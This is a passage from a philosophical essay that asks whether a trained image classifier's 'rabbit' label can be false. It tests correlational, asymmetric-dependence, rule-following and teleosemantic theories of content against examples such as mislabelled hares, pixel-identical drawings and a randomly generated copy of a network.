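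Choosing the most specific candidate no longer helps. The most specific property these pictures share is being one of the 500 rabbit pictures in the training set, and a label with that meaning would be false of every new rabbit picture. Dretske could dismiss this property as an accident of the collection, because he wanted correlations that hold by law. But once training has fixed the weights, the correlation between the label and S is the one that most plausibly holds by law.

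Cash thinks "kangaroo or wallaby" is a misleading description of what Diedre learned. If her teacher showed her only kangaroos and, for contrast, walruses, she may have learned to pick out animals that hop on their back legs. Her state would then be true of a wallaby and of a frog. This is more plausible than a long list of alternatives, and like property S, it gives everything that triggers the state a common feature. But kangaroos also differ from walruses in having long ears and no tusks, and Diedre's training fits those descriptions just as well.

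### Looser correlation

Dretske later accepted imperfect correlations, which makes room for error. Sober, Shapiro and Roche say in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief and its content only have to be positively correlated. The classifier's label is positively correlated with rabbits, since it raises the probability of a rabbit from 0.1 to 0.9, but 100 of the pictures with that label show no rabbit.

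But the label also raises the probability of many other things, such as fur, long ears, hares in dim light and property S. Buckner describes a bird whose state, like that of Egan's frog, correlates with flies, prey and small dark moving specks. While the bird was learning, each of these also correlated to some degree with getting food, so the rewards did not single out any of them as what the state is about. (Dretske's later answer, that learning gives the state a function, adds something beyond correlation.)

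Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, examined whether probabilities alone could determine a representation's content. For the classifier, a theory would have to imply that the label means "rabbit" rather than "rabbit or hare" (the disjunction problem), and that it refers to the rabbit rather than to the light or pixels between the rabbit and the label (the distality problem). Roche and Sober considered 8 basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some could solve one problem and some the other, but none could solve both. This is strong evidence against explaining content by probabilities alone, though it doesn't rule out theories that add something else.

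Similar difficulties arise in research on large networks. Two networks can be compared by checking whether inputs that one encodes similarly are also encoded similarly by the other. Some researchers found that this agreement grows as networks get bigger and better, and suggested that the networks are converging on a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that such a measure cannot show what a network's internal states represent, or distinguish a correct state from an error. They also describe a follow-up study which showed that the number of possible chance correlations grows with model size. Much of the agreement disappeared when the study corrected for this.

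### Limiting the candidates to natural kinds

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory avoids property S by limiting what a state can mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory applies only to terms for natural kinds, such as animal species and chemical substances. A term in someone's thought refers to the kind whose members trigger it in the largest proportion of that person's encounters with them.

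Rupert's theory is about thinkers, but we can try it on the classifier. Suppose the collection has 400 pictures of hares, including the 100 in dim light. Rabbits trigger the label in 90 per cent of their pictures and hares in 25 per cent. "Rabbit, or hare in dim light" is not a natural kind, and neither is S. If no other kind does better than rabbits, the label means "rabbit", and the labels on the 100 hares are errors, as they are on the object reading.

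This is the best result so far for the object reading, but a few added pictures can reverse it. Suppose an engineer adds 20 pictures of pikas, small relatives of rabbits, and the network labels 19 of them "rabbit". Pikas now trigger the label 95 per cent of the time, so the theory implies that the label means "pika" and that all 900 labels on rabbits are false.

The result also depends entirely on the restriction to natural kinds. According to the encyclopedia, whenever a dog causes a state, it does so through some pattern in the senses, so dogs can never be more efficient than those patterns. Arrays with property S always trigger the label. The theory selects rabbits instead only because it excludes such arrays in advance, and nothing in the classifier corresponds to that exclusion. The theory also doesn't cover the labels "lamp" and "toaster", because lamps and toasters are not natural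 kinds.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to look at how a state's causes depend on one another. A cow at night can cause the horse state only because it looks like a horse, and horses cause that state. But horses would still cause it if the woman learned to recognise cows in the dark. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a state means "horse" if three conditions hold:

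1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and horses do not depend on those other causes in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, whatever the history of the state.

Without the third condition, the theory would give the wrong result for Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivation did not mean "food". The condition also rules out the argument that hares would never have triggered a classifier's label if the training pictures had not included rabbits. This may be true, but it concerns how the network got its weights, while the theory is about what depends on what now that the network has them.

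Cummins uses mice and shrews to show that it is hard to say what depends on what. If we apply his argument to rabbits and hares, Fodor needs it to be true that if rabbits stopped triggering the label, hares would stop too, but that if hares stopped, rabbits would continue.

Rabbits could stop triggering the label because someone changed the weights so that S no longer triggered it, and then hares would stop too. Rabbits could also stop because a disease changed how they look, and then hares would continue. Hares could likewise stop because of a change in the weights or in how hares look. Fodor's two claims are both true only if we imagine that the weights change in the rabbit case and the animals' appearance changes in the hare case. Cummins admits that he has no decisive objection to treating the cases differently, but he doubts that such an arrangement could explain why a state means what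 it does.

Fodor could answer that we should imagine whichever change is smallest. Boghossian replies that the size of a physical change need not match what a state means. He imagines a substance that people cannot distinguish from water until a tiny change to their noses makes it smell foul. They could then easily apply the word "water" to that substance alone, while learning to apply it to water alone might take much larger changes, but the word would still mean water. Similarly, suppose a network already responds strongly to the black tips of a hare's ears. A small change to its weights might restrict the label to hares, while restricting it to rabbits might take a larger one. That would not show that the label had meant "hare".

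### Whether the theory selects property S

The distality problem is more serious for this theory. A rabbit can trigger the label only through a pixel array with property S. If someone changed the weights so that arrays with S no longer triggered the label, rabbits would no longer trigger it. But if someone dyed every rabbit bright blue, so that photographs of them no longer had S, arrays with S would still trigger the label. The link between rabbits and the label therefore depends on the link between S and the label, but not the other way round. The label seems to mean S by Fodor's conditions.

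Fodor considered this objection for human thoughts and replied that almost any pattern of stimulation can make someone think of a cow, given the right background knowledge. A farmer might think of one after catching a faint smell or seeing a gate left open. The list of such patterns is endless, and Fodor held that a basic term cannot mean an endless list of alternatives, which would leave the cow as the only candidate for the term's meaning. Boghossian accepts this for the sake of argument but thinks it is open to doubt, and Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute Fodor's reasoning.

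The reply doesn't work for a trained image classifier, whatever its merits for people. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-100 picture takes one of 256 values, there are 256³⁰⁷² possible pictures. That number has 7,399 digits, but it is finite, and the weights determine which pictures get the label, so background knowledge can't add to them. Giving the classifier a microphone wouldn't change this, because the sound would only add more numbers to the input array.

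Fodor's defenders could object that S is too strange a property to appear in a law, even if the list is finite. But the weights give an exact rule for S, which engineers can run on any array, whereas rabbits trigger the label only most of the time. It would be odd to count the link with rabbits as a law and not the link with S. If the theory excludes S for being unnatural, asymmetric dependence no longer decides what the label means.

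The theory could also give the label no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches this result for a person who recognises dogs by many separate looks and sounds. If one look stopped causing the thought of a dog, the other looks and sounds would still cause it, so there is no basic law on which all the rest depend. The encyclopedia also reports an objection by Adams and Aizawa that electrodes could cause a brain state whether or not dogs ever did. Similarly, a memory fault could make a computer print "rabbit" regardless of what rabbits or arrays with S usually make it print. Unless Fodor sets such causes aside, nothing meets his second condition.

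A system that keeps learning would be closer to Fodor's case. Cummins describes Dretske's argument about an organism that can learn to use any stimulus as a sign of something it needs. The stimuli change over its lifetime while the need stays the same, so no fixed set of stimuli correlates with its state throughout. A classifier with frozen weights can't learn new stimuli in this way, which makes it an unusually hard case for theories that say such states represent things in the world.

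### What a rule requires and what a machine does

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives a reason to doubt that the training pictures themselves show which rule the label should follow. Kripke found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the book presents it as it struck Kripke, who may have misread Wittgenstein.

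Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, but if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer, given what she meant before.

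Suppose no training picture shows a rabbit on a chessboard. The training set then fits both the rule "print 'rabbit' for rabbits" and the rule "print 'rabbit' for rabbits, except on chessboards, where the answer is 'toaster'". If the network prints "toaster" for a rabbit on a chessboard, it has broken the first rule and followed the second. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, so nearly all of the 256³⁰⁷² possible pixel arrays are missing from it, and a rule could give those any labels and still fit the training set.

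This resembles the puzzle about grue emeralds, but Goodman asked which pattern we should expect to continue, while Kripke's sceptic asks which rule someone was following. Even complete knowledge of the future would not answer the sceptic's question, because a person can break a rule she is following.

The obvious reply is that the woman was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as glass tends to break when dropped. On a dispositional theory, she means addition because she would give the sum for numbers she has never added.

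Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before reading them. This objection doesn't apply to the classifier, which has finitely many possible inputs and weights that determine an output for each. Its dispositions distinguish the two rules about rabbits, since it will print either "rabbit" or "toaster" for each array that shows a rabbit on a chessboard.

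His other objection is harder to avoid. A rule determines what someone should answer, which may differ from what she is disposed to answer. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, she is disposed to give wrong sums. A theory on which her dispositions determine what she means has to say that she is correctly calculating some other function. The classifier is likewise disposed to give the label "rabbit" to arrays with S, and if its dispositions also set the standard, every label it gives is right.

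Kripke also considers an adding machine, which seems to embody a definite rule but can give a wrong answer when its gears slip. To call this a malfunction, we need to know what program the designer intended. A different designer could have wanted the gears to slip at that point, and then the same machine would be working as intended.

This weakens even the modest standard that the pixel reading seemed to offer. The damaged chip's "squirrel" was wrong only if the trained weights set the rule. But an engineer might flip digits in memory on purpose, to test how well the network works when damaged, and "squirrel" would then be the correct output of the altered program. If the machine's actual behaviour sets the rule, its output is never an error, even when the chip is broken.

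Kripke aimed the argument at people, so it doesn't show that people have something classifiers lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it as a challenge to the idea that there are any facts about what words mean or what thoughts are about. Someone who uses it to deny that a classifier's label has a correct meaning needs to explain why the word "rabbit" has one when a person uses it.

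Dispositionalists usually answer that only dispositions under ideal conditions count. The woman means addition if she would give the right sum when rested, attentive and equipped with enough memory. On this view, her slips when tired are mistakes. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already assuming that she means addition. A sceptic who thinks she means quus would choose conditions in which she answers 5.

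Boghossian adds that, for people, no list of ideal conditions could rule out every mistake. Someone may see a currawong, a black-and-white Australian bird, and think it is a magpie because he believes there are no currawongs in Australia. Almost any belief could lead to such a mistake when combined with others. The ideal conditions would have to exclude all these beliefs without mentioning what any belief is about.

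A classifier has no such beliefs, so the dispositionalist might hope that a short list of conditions is enough: daylight, a clean lens, an animal that fills the frame and no tampering with the picture. These conditions would exclude the dim light in which the network confuses rabbits with hares, and the alterations that get a picture of a panda labelled "gibbon". The network might still label a plush rabbit "rabbit", however good the light. But the list suits someone who wants to identify animals. Someone using the same network to find hares at dusk would want dim pictures, and nothing in the network's weights makes daylight the better test.

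## Whether training gives the label a function it can fail

Nothing in a trained classifier's weights makes daylight a better test of its labels than dusk, but the weights also have a history. A training program changed them many thousands of times, each time to bring the network's output closer to the recorded labels. Hearts have a similar kind of history, and a heart that stops has failed at something, whatever anyone wants from it. Teleosemantic theories of content treat a false representation as this kind of failure.

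### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Steve, a speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, gives the usual explanation that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts kept those ancestors alive by circulating blood, and the noise played no part. Like the damaged pineal gland, a stopped heart keeps its function because of what earlier hearts did.

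According to the etiological theory of function, an organ's function is whatever past organs of its type did that caused natural selection to favour them. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, because functions can lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of penguin flippers, which are not for flying even though they descend from limbs that selection shaped for flight.

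Classifiers do not reproduce, and training usually adjusts a single network instead of producing many and keeping the best. Many teleosemantic theories can allow for this, because they accept learning as a source of functions alongside evolution. According to the encyclopedia, Garson argues that retaining some things rather than others can count as selection even if nothing copies them. If selection is defined loosely enough, a network's weights count as selected, because their effect on the loss explains why they have the values they do.

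Something can fail at its function without misrepresenting anything, as a stopped heart does. A theory of content therefore also has to specify which functions make a state about something else, and the main accounts disagree on this.

### Four accounts of the frog

The frog in Egan's example snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are mostly flies but occasionally lead pellets. Egan lets the theorist choose how to describe the brain state that triggers the snap, whereas according to teleosemantic theories, the state's content depends on the frog's history.

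Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can keep this function even when it fails to indicate anything, so he could allow for error without loosening his strict definition of indication. He tested the idea on sea bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them down towards magnetic north and into the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that his theory did not determine which description is correct. The same problem arises for a frog with one fixed way of detecting prey, so his account leaves open whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet.

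Ruth Millikan explains what a representation means by looking at what uses it. On her theory, every representation has a producer and a consumer, which selection or learning has fitted to work together. For example, a beaver that slaps the water with its tail is a producer, and the beavers that dive when they hear it are consumers. Diving helped their ancestors when the slap coincided with danger, so the slap means "danger here and now". The slap only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving to help overall. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is the consumer. Catching prey helped frogs survive by feeding them, so the visual state means "frog food here", and it is false of the pellet.

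For Karen Neander, what a state represents depends on what selection favoured its producer for responding to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for detecting it. Selection favoured a response to things that look small and dark and move, because they were often nutritious. The frog's state is therefore true of the pellet. A frog can still be wrong on this account, as when certain kinds of brain damage make it try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

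Nicholas Shea asks what explains an organism's stable success at a task. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out his answer and applies his theory to AI systems. Frogs kept their disposition to snap at little black flying things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects. The frog's task is to catch flies, or nutritious objects, and it fails when it catches a pellet instead.

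| Account | What fixes the content | The frog's state | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state has the function of indicating | Undecided | Undecided |
| Millikan | What its consumer needed | Frog food | Mistake |
| Neander | What selection favoured its producer for responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No mistake |
| Shea | What explains stable success at the task | A fly, or something nutritious | Mistake |

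Further experiments on frogs may not settle the matter. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts that shared only the general shape and movement of worms. Millikan, Neander and Shea could all accept this evidence about which features the frog uses, because their disagreement is about which part of the frog's history fixes the content.

### What training kept the weights for

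For a classifier, the corresponding question is which property of the training pictures explains why it has the weights it has. Property S cannot be the answer, because every network, however bad, gives the label "rabbit" to exactly the arrays that have its own version of S. This is true even before training, when the weights are random, so S cannot explain why training kept some weights and changed others. Teleosemantics does better here than the theories based on correlation, which kept selecting S.

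The most direct explanation of why training kept certain weights is that their output matched the recorded labels better than the output of other weights did. This explanation refers neither to rabbits nor to how they look. It leaves open whether the explanation can be extended to include whatever made people write "rabbit" in the records.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the 2025 paper that follows Shea, considers a similar question about language models. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet, and a language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is a failure if the model's task is to give true answers, and a success if its task is to predict what people write. The paper uses the model's training to determine which task it has. Most language models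 first learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in existing text. That training depends only on what came next, so it does not select against a false continuation that fits the text. Some models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. The paper argues that this further training does select against false answers for being false, so truth becomes part of the model's task.

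Training an image classifier resembles both next-word prediction and training on human ratings. The recorded labels are fixed answers, like the next word in a text, and matching one lowers the loss whether or not it is true. But people chose the labels by judging what the pictures show, much as raters judge a language model's answers. If human judgement can make truth part of a language model's task, it can presumably make recognizing rabbits, or at least things that look like rabbits, part of a classifier's task.

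Whether rabbits or their look explains which outputs lowered the loss depends on the collection of training pictures. If it includes plush rabbits that people recorded as toys, training worked against the label "rabbit" for them, so looking like a rabbit does not fully explain which outputs lowered the loss. If it has no plush rabbits, both explanations fit every picture equally well. Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty about frogs that snap at flies. If the flies in a pond were the only small, dark, moving things there, snapping at flies was as useful to the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

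A classifier's success with new pictures does not settle the matter. Some philosophers of science argue that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies this argument to networks, whose success with new data would be just as miraculous, it argues, if their internal states did not correspond to things in the world. This is a good reason to deny that a classifier has merely memorised its training pictures. But fur, ears and grass are also things in the world, and a network that relies on them will do well with new photographs taken under similar conditions, so any of them could explain its success.

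Neander's account gives the most surprising results. Suppose most of the rabbits in the collection sat on grass, and responding to grass lowered the loss. Training then favoured the network for responding to grass, as evolution favoured frogs for responding to small dark things. If the label's content includes every feature of this kind, "rabbit" may be correct for an empty meadow. The label "gibbon" on the altered panda could be correct or an error, depending on the added pattern. If the pattern also occurs in ordinary photographs of gibbons and helped the network recognise them, responding to it is part of what training favoured. If the alteration exploits a quirk that never affected the loss, the response is a by-product, like the heart's thump, and the label is an error. The difference between features and bugs did not settle which labels are false of the animal, but here it would matter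 to whether the network had done what training shaped it to do.

### Hares that people recorded as rabbits

Suppose the collection has 500 pictures labelled "rabbit", but 25 of them (5 per cent) show hares that someone mistook for rabbits, and the collection has no other hares. One might still expect the label to be about rabbits, with a few mistakes in the records.

But the training program treats the 25 hares the same way as the 475 rabbits. If p is the probability that the network currently gives to "rabbit" for a picture, the derivative of the loss with respect to the picture's "rabbit" score is p − 1, whether the picture shows a hare or a rabbit. This is negative, so training on a hare raises its "rabbit" score. If the label's function is to do what training favoured, the label has acquired the function of covering hares, or at least hares like these.

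The result changes if the collection also has 475 hares that people correctly recorded as "hare". For those pictures the rate is simply p. Suppose the network cannot tell the 25 mislabelled hares from the rest, and gives all 500 the same probability of being rabbits. The rates then add up to

25 · (p − 1) + 475 · p = 500p − 25.

At p = 0.5 this comes to 225, and since it is positive, training lowers the score. The sum reaches zero at p = 0.05, which is the share of hares that people recorded as rabbits. The network will then label hares "hare", including the 25, and training has worked against calling them rabbits. (A large network might instead memorise the 25 pictures and print "rabbit" for those alone.)

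The four accounts also disagree about the harder case, where training does not include the correctly labelled hares. On Dretske's account, the label cannot have had the function of indicating rabbits if it also occurred with hares throughout training, because his strict definition allows no exceptions. A better candidate for its function is indicating "rabbit or hare". On Neander's, the label covers whatever features the network learned to respond to, and since hares share most of them with rabbits, it might have covered hares even without the 25 pictures. On Shea's, the answer depends on how we describe the task. Labelling these hares "rabbit" is a success if the task is to match the records, but a failure that training did not register if the task is to pick out rabbits.

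Each mislabelled hare shaped the classifier's weights in the same way as a rabbit did. This weakens a reply that Millikan can make, which is that the label was true often enough because it was right for 475 of the 500 pictures, just as a beaver's slap still means danger if one in twenty is a false alarm. A false alarm did not help the beavers that dived, and a pellet did not help the frog that swallowed it. Such failures affect evolution whether or not anyone notices them, but training relies on the recorded labels, so a wrong label has the same effect as a correct one.

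To call the 25 labels mistakes, we have to appeal to what the labellers were trying to do, which was to mark rabbits. That is a good reason, but a theory that uses functions to explain original content cannot rely on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such a theory would be circular if those functions depended on other states with content. If the labellers' intentions exclude hares, the standard for the label comes from their thoughts about rabbits rather than from the classifier itself.

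An engineer could also retrain the network without the 25 pictures. If the new network still labels hares "rabbit", the mistaken records made little difference, and the old network probably labelled hares that way only because they look like rabbits. If the new network labels them "squirrel", the old network labelled them "rabbit" because of the records. The experiment would show whether training selected for labelling hares "rabbit" or produced it as a by-product, but it would not show that the records were wrong.

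### What uses the label

Millikan's account gives no verdict until we know what the consumer is, and a classifier has several candidates.

Later layers of the network use the numbers that earlier layers produce. During training, an internal state helped these later layers when it led them to a score that fitted the record, so its content would be something like "a pattern that goes with the record 'rabbit'". This reasoning gives content to the internal state but not to the printed label, which no later layer uses.

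The training program uses the network's output to calculate the loss. If the program is the consumer, "rabbit" means that this is the kind of picture people record as "rabbit", and the label is right for the mislabelled hares. But the program is a doubtful consumer, because it does not benefit from a low loss and usually isn't running once the classifier is in use.

People and other programs use the label after training. A wildlife charity counting rabbits gets an accurate count when the classifier gives the label to every rabbit and nothing else. Suppose a farmer connects the classifier to an alarm, tries several versions and keeps the one that saves the most lettuces. The alarm does its job when it sounds for an animal that eats lettuces, whether a rabbit or a hare.

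| Consumer | When the output helps it | Rough content | A hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers (internal state only) | The score fits the record | A pattern that goes with the record "rabbit" | Right, if people recorded such hares as rabbits |
| Training program | The label matches the record | A picture that people record as "rabbit" | Right, if people recorded such hares as rabbits |
| Charity | A rabbit is present | Rabbit | Wrong |
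| Garden alarm | A lettuce-eater is present | Lettuce-eater | Right |

One objection to the last row is that the network cannot detect what an animal eats. Paul Pietroski made the same objection to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this, and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. If she is right, the label can likewise be about eating lettuces.

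A more serious difficulty for the last two rows is that her account requires producers and consumers to be fitted to each other. The farmer's choice among versions might count as fitting. But if the charity downloads a finished classifier, its needs played no part in shaping the weights, and the label is about rabbits only because the charity uses it that way. The coin machine shipped to Panama is the same kind of case.

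Mallory reaches a similarly modest view of content in language models. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a program encodes words. Programmers often produce them by training a network to predict which words appear near one another. Mallory argues that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. On this account, the embedding for "rabbit" describes how the word is used, and it could be inaccurate about that without misrepresenting rabbits. He also thinks that embeddings both describe how things are and direct what happens next, as a beaver's slap both signals danger and prompts other beavers to dive. In a 2023 talk on the same subject, Mallory asked how far designers' intentions determine what an artefact is for, which is also the difficulty with the mislabelled hares.

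Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to ask what a model's internal states represent without specifying a task. They recommend finding out which components of a network use a given state (its consumers) and how that state contributes to success and failure. This would identify the later layers that act on the state, but an engineer would still have to decide whether success meant matching the record or finding a rabbit.

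Another question is what makes something a consumer at all. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has in a system already organised to use content, and so cannot explain how such a system first arises. The objection is to the idea of organised use, not to natural selection, which the paper accepts as a process that involves no representation. A layer of a network multiplies numbers and passes on the results, so calling it a consumer of messages about rabbits assumes part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

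### Pixels as a means of finding rabbits

All teleosemantic theories face the distality problem. A frog responds to a fly only by responding to the light the fly reflects, so selection for responding to flies was also selection for responding to that light. The theories have to explain why the frog's state is not about the light.

Dretske's answer was that the creature has to be able to keep learning new signs of the distant thing, which excludes classifiers with frozen weights. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. Millikan's answer is that the frog's prey-catching system did its job when there was food, and the light mattered only because it came from food. Neander adds that selection favoured frogs for responding to certain patterns of light because this was a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, and not the other way round.

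These answers are plausible for the frog, but they don't obviously carry over to a classifier. Frogs would starve if someone replaced every fly in their pond with light that looked the same to them. Now suppose someone replaced every training photograph with a computer drawing that had exactly the same pixel values, and kept the recorded labels. With the same starting weights and the same order of pictures, training would produce exactly the same network, although no rabbit had played any part in it.

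Defenders of the object reading could reply that rabbits did play a part, because the real pictures are photographs and the people who collected them wanted a program that could find rabbits. Those collectors planned for the program to respond to rabbits by responding to pixels, as Neander's condition requires. But then the condition is met only because of what people planned. The training program adjusts the weights until the outputs match the records, and nothing in it makes responding to pixels a means of responding to rabbits.

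The replacement test does not support the pixel reading either. Training would have produced a different network if people had recorded different labels for the same arrays, so the records matter as well as the pixels. If people worked from the pictures alone, the content that best fits this history is something like "a picture that people would call a rabbit", which is close to the appearance reading. Under this reading, the labels for the static and the altered rabbit photograph are errors, and the label for a convincing plush rabbit is correct unless people labeled such toys differently in the collection.

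A child who learns the word "rabbit" from a picture book may be in a better position. Millikan argues that evolution has given people learning mechanisms for recognising particular sorts of thing, such as faces or species of animal. When a child uses such a mechanism to learn from a few rabbits, the resulting state has the function of recognising that species, even though the child has seen only some of the ways rabbits can look. A general mechanism can pass a function to a new product in this way. An octopus's skin may produce a pattern that no octopus has displayed before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal against its current background.

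The training program could also pass on a function, but a much less specific one. Its job is to fit a network to whatever records it receives, so the function it passes on is to fit these records, not to recognise a species.

### Several functions at once

A trait may have more than one function even when its history is completely known. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary population of antelopes in which selection favours a new shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelopes live on higher ground, where they find better grass, grow stronger and leave more offspring. Each of these effects helps explain why the trait spread. A classifier's weights have a similar chain of effects. They make the classifier respond to ears and fur, so its labels match the records, and it passes the engineer's tests and ends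 up in a product.

Millikan and Neander respond by using a general principle to pick out a link in the chain. Nicholas Agar instead combines several links, suggesting that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving frog food". An equivalent content for the label would be "rabbit that looks like a rabbit". The label would then be false of the plush toy and the meadow, but also of a shaved rabbit.

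Manolo Martínez proposes that the content is the natural kind that explains why the other properties occur together. For the frog, this is something like "fly". His proposal is perhaps the best teleosemantic argument for the object reading, because the species explains why long ears, soft fur and a certain outline so often occur in the same picture. But the 25 hares are a problem, because rabbits and hares belong to the same biological family. That family explains the features of all 500 pictures, while the rabbit species explains those of only 475. Like Rupert's theory, the proposal also doesn't cover "lamp" and "toaster".

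Some teleosemantic theorists accept that the frog's state has no single exact content. Karl Bergman compares this to vagueness. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but a man with a full head of hair is certainly not. The comparison fits the classifier fairly well. If its history supports both "rabbit" and "picture that people would call a rabbit", there may be no fact about whether the label is wrong for a plush toy. On either reading, the label is wrong for the meadow and for static. A standard can therefore produce definite errors without being exact, though those who prefer Neander's account will disagree about the meadow.

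### Looking for mistakes inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal states of neural networks represent. John, the other speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, argues that their usual methods overlook misrepresentation. Suppose a network has an internal pattern of activity that represents horses, and a picture of a cow at night activates it by mistake. Most methods look for a pattern that is active when, and only when, a horse is involved. Researchers using them would either miss this pattern or conclude that it represents a mixture of things, even though it represents horses and is sometimes wrong. John suggests looking at what training optimised the pattern to do, although he doesn't claim that this is necessarily the right approach.

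His criticism applies to more than correlation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes theories that base a state's content on the information it carries from theories that base it on how the system uses the state. Researchers already study use by altering an internal state and seeing how the output changes. But if they activate the horse pattern and the network outputs "horse", they learn only what the pattern does, which is the same when a cow activates it.

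Training records can sometimes help determine whether a response is a mistake. Suppose an internal pattern is active for 900 pictures of rabbits and 100 pictures of hares in dim light. If the training set included similar hares that people had labeled "hare", and the pattern raised their "rabbit" score, it increased the loss on those pictures. The pattern survived training because it helped classify rabbits, so there is a good case for calling its response to hares a mistake. If the training set had no hares in dim light, training never worked against that response, and we can't tell from the records whether the pattern is a rabbit detector that makes mistakes or a detector of both rabbits and hares in dim light.

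A model's training history also affects how to read an experiment on it. The 2025 paper on language models discusses work by Chen and colleagues, who found directions in two models' internal states that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed a city's state away from its true position, the models got much worse at naming the country it was in. This suggests that the models use a map of the real world. But both models had learned only to predict text, so the paper argues that the researchers should have measured success by how probable an answer was in text, not by whether it was true. It also recommends altering the states to fit the rival structure, based on how often the names occur together, and comparing which change affects success more.

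A reader who commented on the conversation rejected the whole approach because he wanted to call a perception right or wrong even when it concerns something that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. He proposed judging a state by the predictions that follow from it. Teleosemantic theorists can answer his example by appealing to functions that come from learning, but the objection is stronger for kinds of picture that played no part in evolution or training.

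### A network with no history

Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, talks as Davidson would and fools Davidson's friends, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. Etiological theories imply that his heart has no function, and the usual teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs, true or false. Many people find these conclusions hard to accept.

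The equivalent for a classifier is a network whose weights came from a random number generator but happen to match a trained network's exactly. It would label every picture as the trained network does. If the label's function comes from training, printing "rabbit" for a picture of a meadow is a mistake for the trained network but not for the randomly generated one.

Millikan and Neander reply that our reaction to Swampman is wrong. Water could not have been anything other than H₂O, although in 1700 it seemed that it could. Similarly, content may depend on history even though we can imagine a case in which it doesn't. David Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says that teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. The encyclopedia attributes this reply partly to his chapter *Teleosemantics*. Critics object that a theory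 that admits even the possibility of Swampman having thoughts no longer explains what content is.

Another option is to drop the requirement of a history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* argues that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can still understand them well as optimised to match the world, just as we can understand a chess grandmaster's moves as attempts to win. This may be enough for Swampman, who can check things and change his mind, but it helps less with the accidental network. We can understand its weights as optimised to match people's records, to find rabbits, or to find things that look like rabbits, and without a history we have even less basis for choosing between these interpretations.

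Swampman is also a stronger objection to teleosemantics about people than about networks. Denying him thoughts seems absurd partly because he would presumably have experiences. If he has a sensation of red, it seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. Few people have this intuition about a list of random numbers, so a teleosemantic theorist can much more plausibly deny that its labels mean anything.

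Shea's view is more moderate. As Landau and Keren explain, he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks Swampman acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. A network with frozen weights cannot learn this way. Engineers might still test the accidental network, find that it labels rabbits well and keep it for that reason. Shea also allows content to depend on functions that come from design, so the network's labels might then have a standard to meet, though only because of what the engineers wanted.

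An ordinary copy of a trained network gets its weights from the original's training, much as an animal's heart comes from its ancestors, so it is not like Swampman. The charity's classifier and the copy it gave to the toy shop therefore have the same history. If training gave the label a function that excludes plush rabbits, both networks make a mistake when they label one "rabbit", even if the shop is pleased with the result. To find out whether training did this, an engineer would need to see the training pictures and learn how people had labelled them, but she would not need to ask either owner.

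## How the world and the community may fix what the label means

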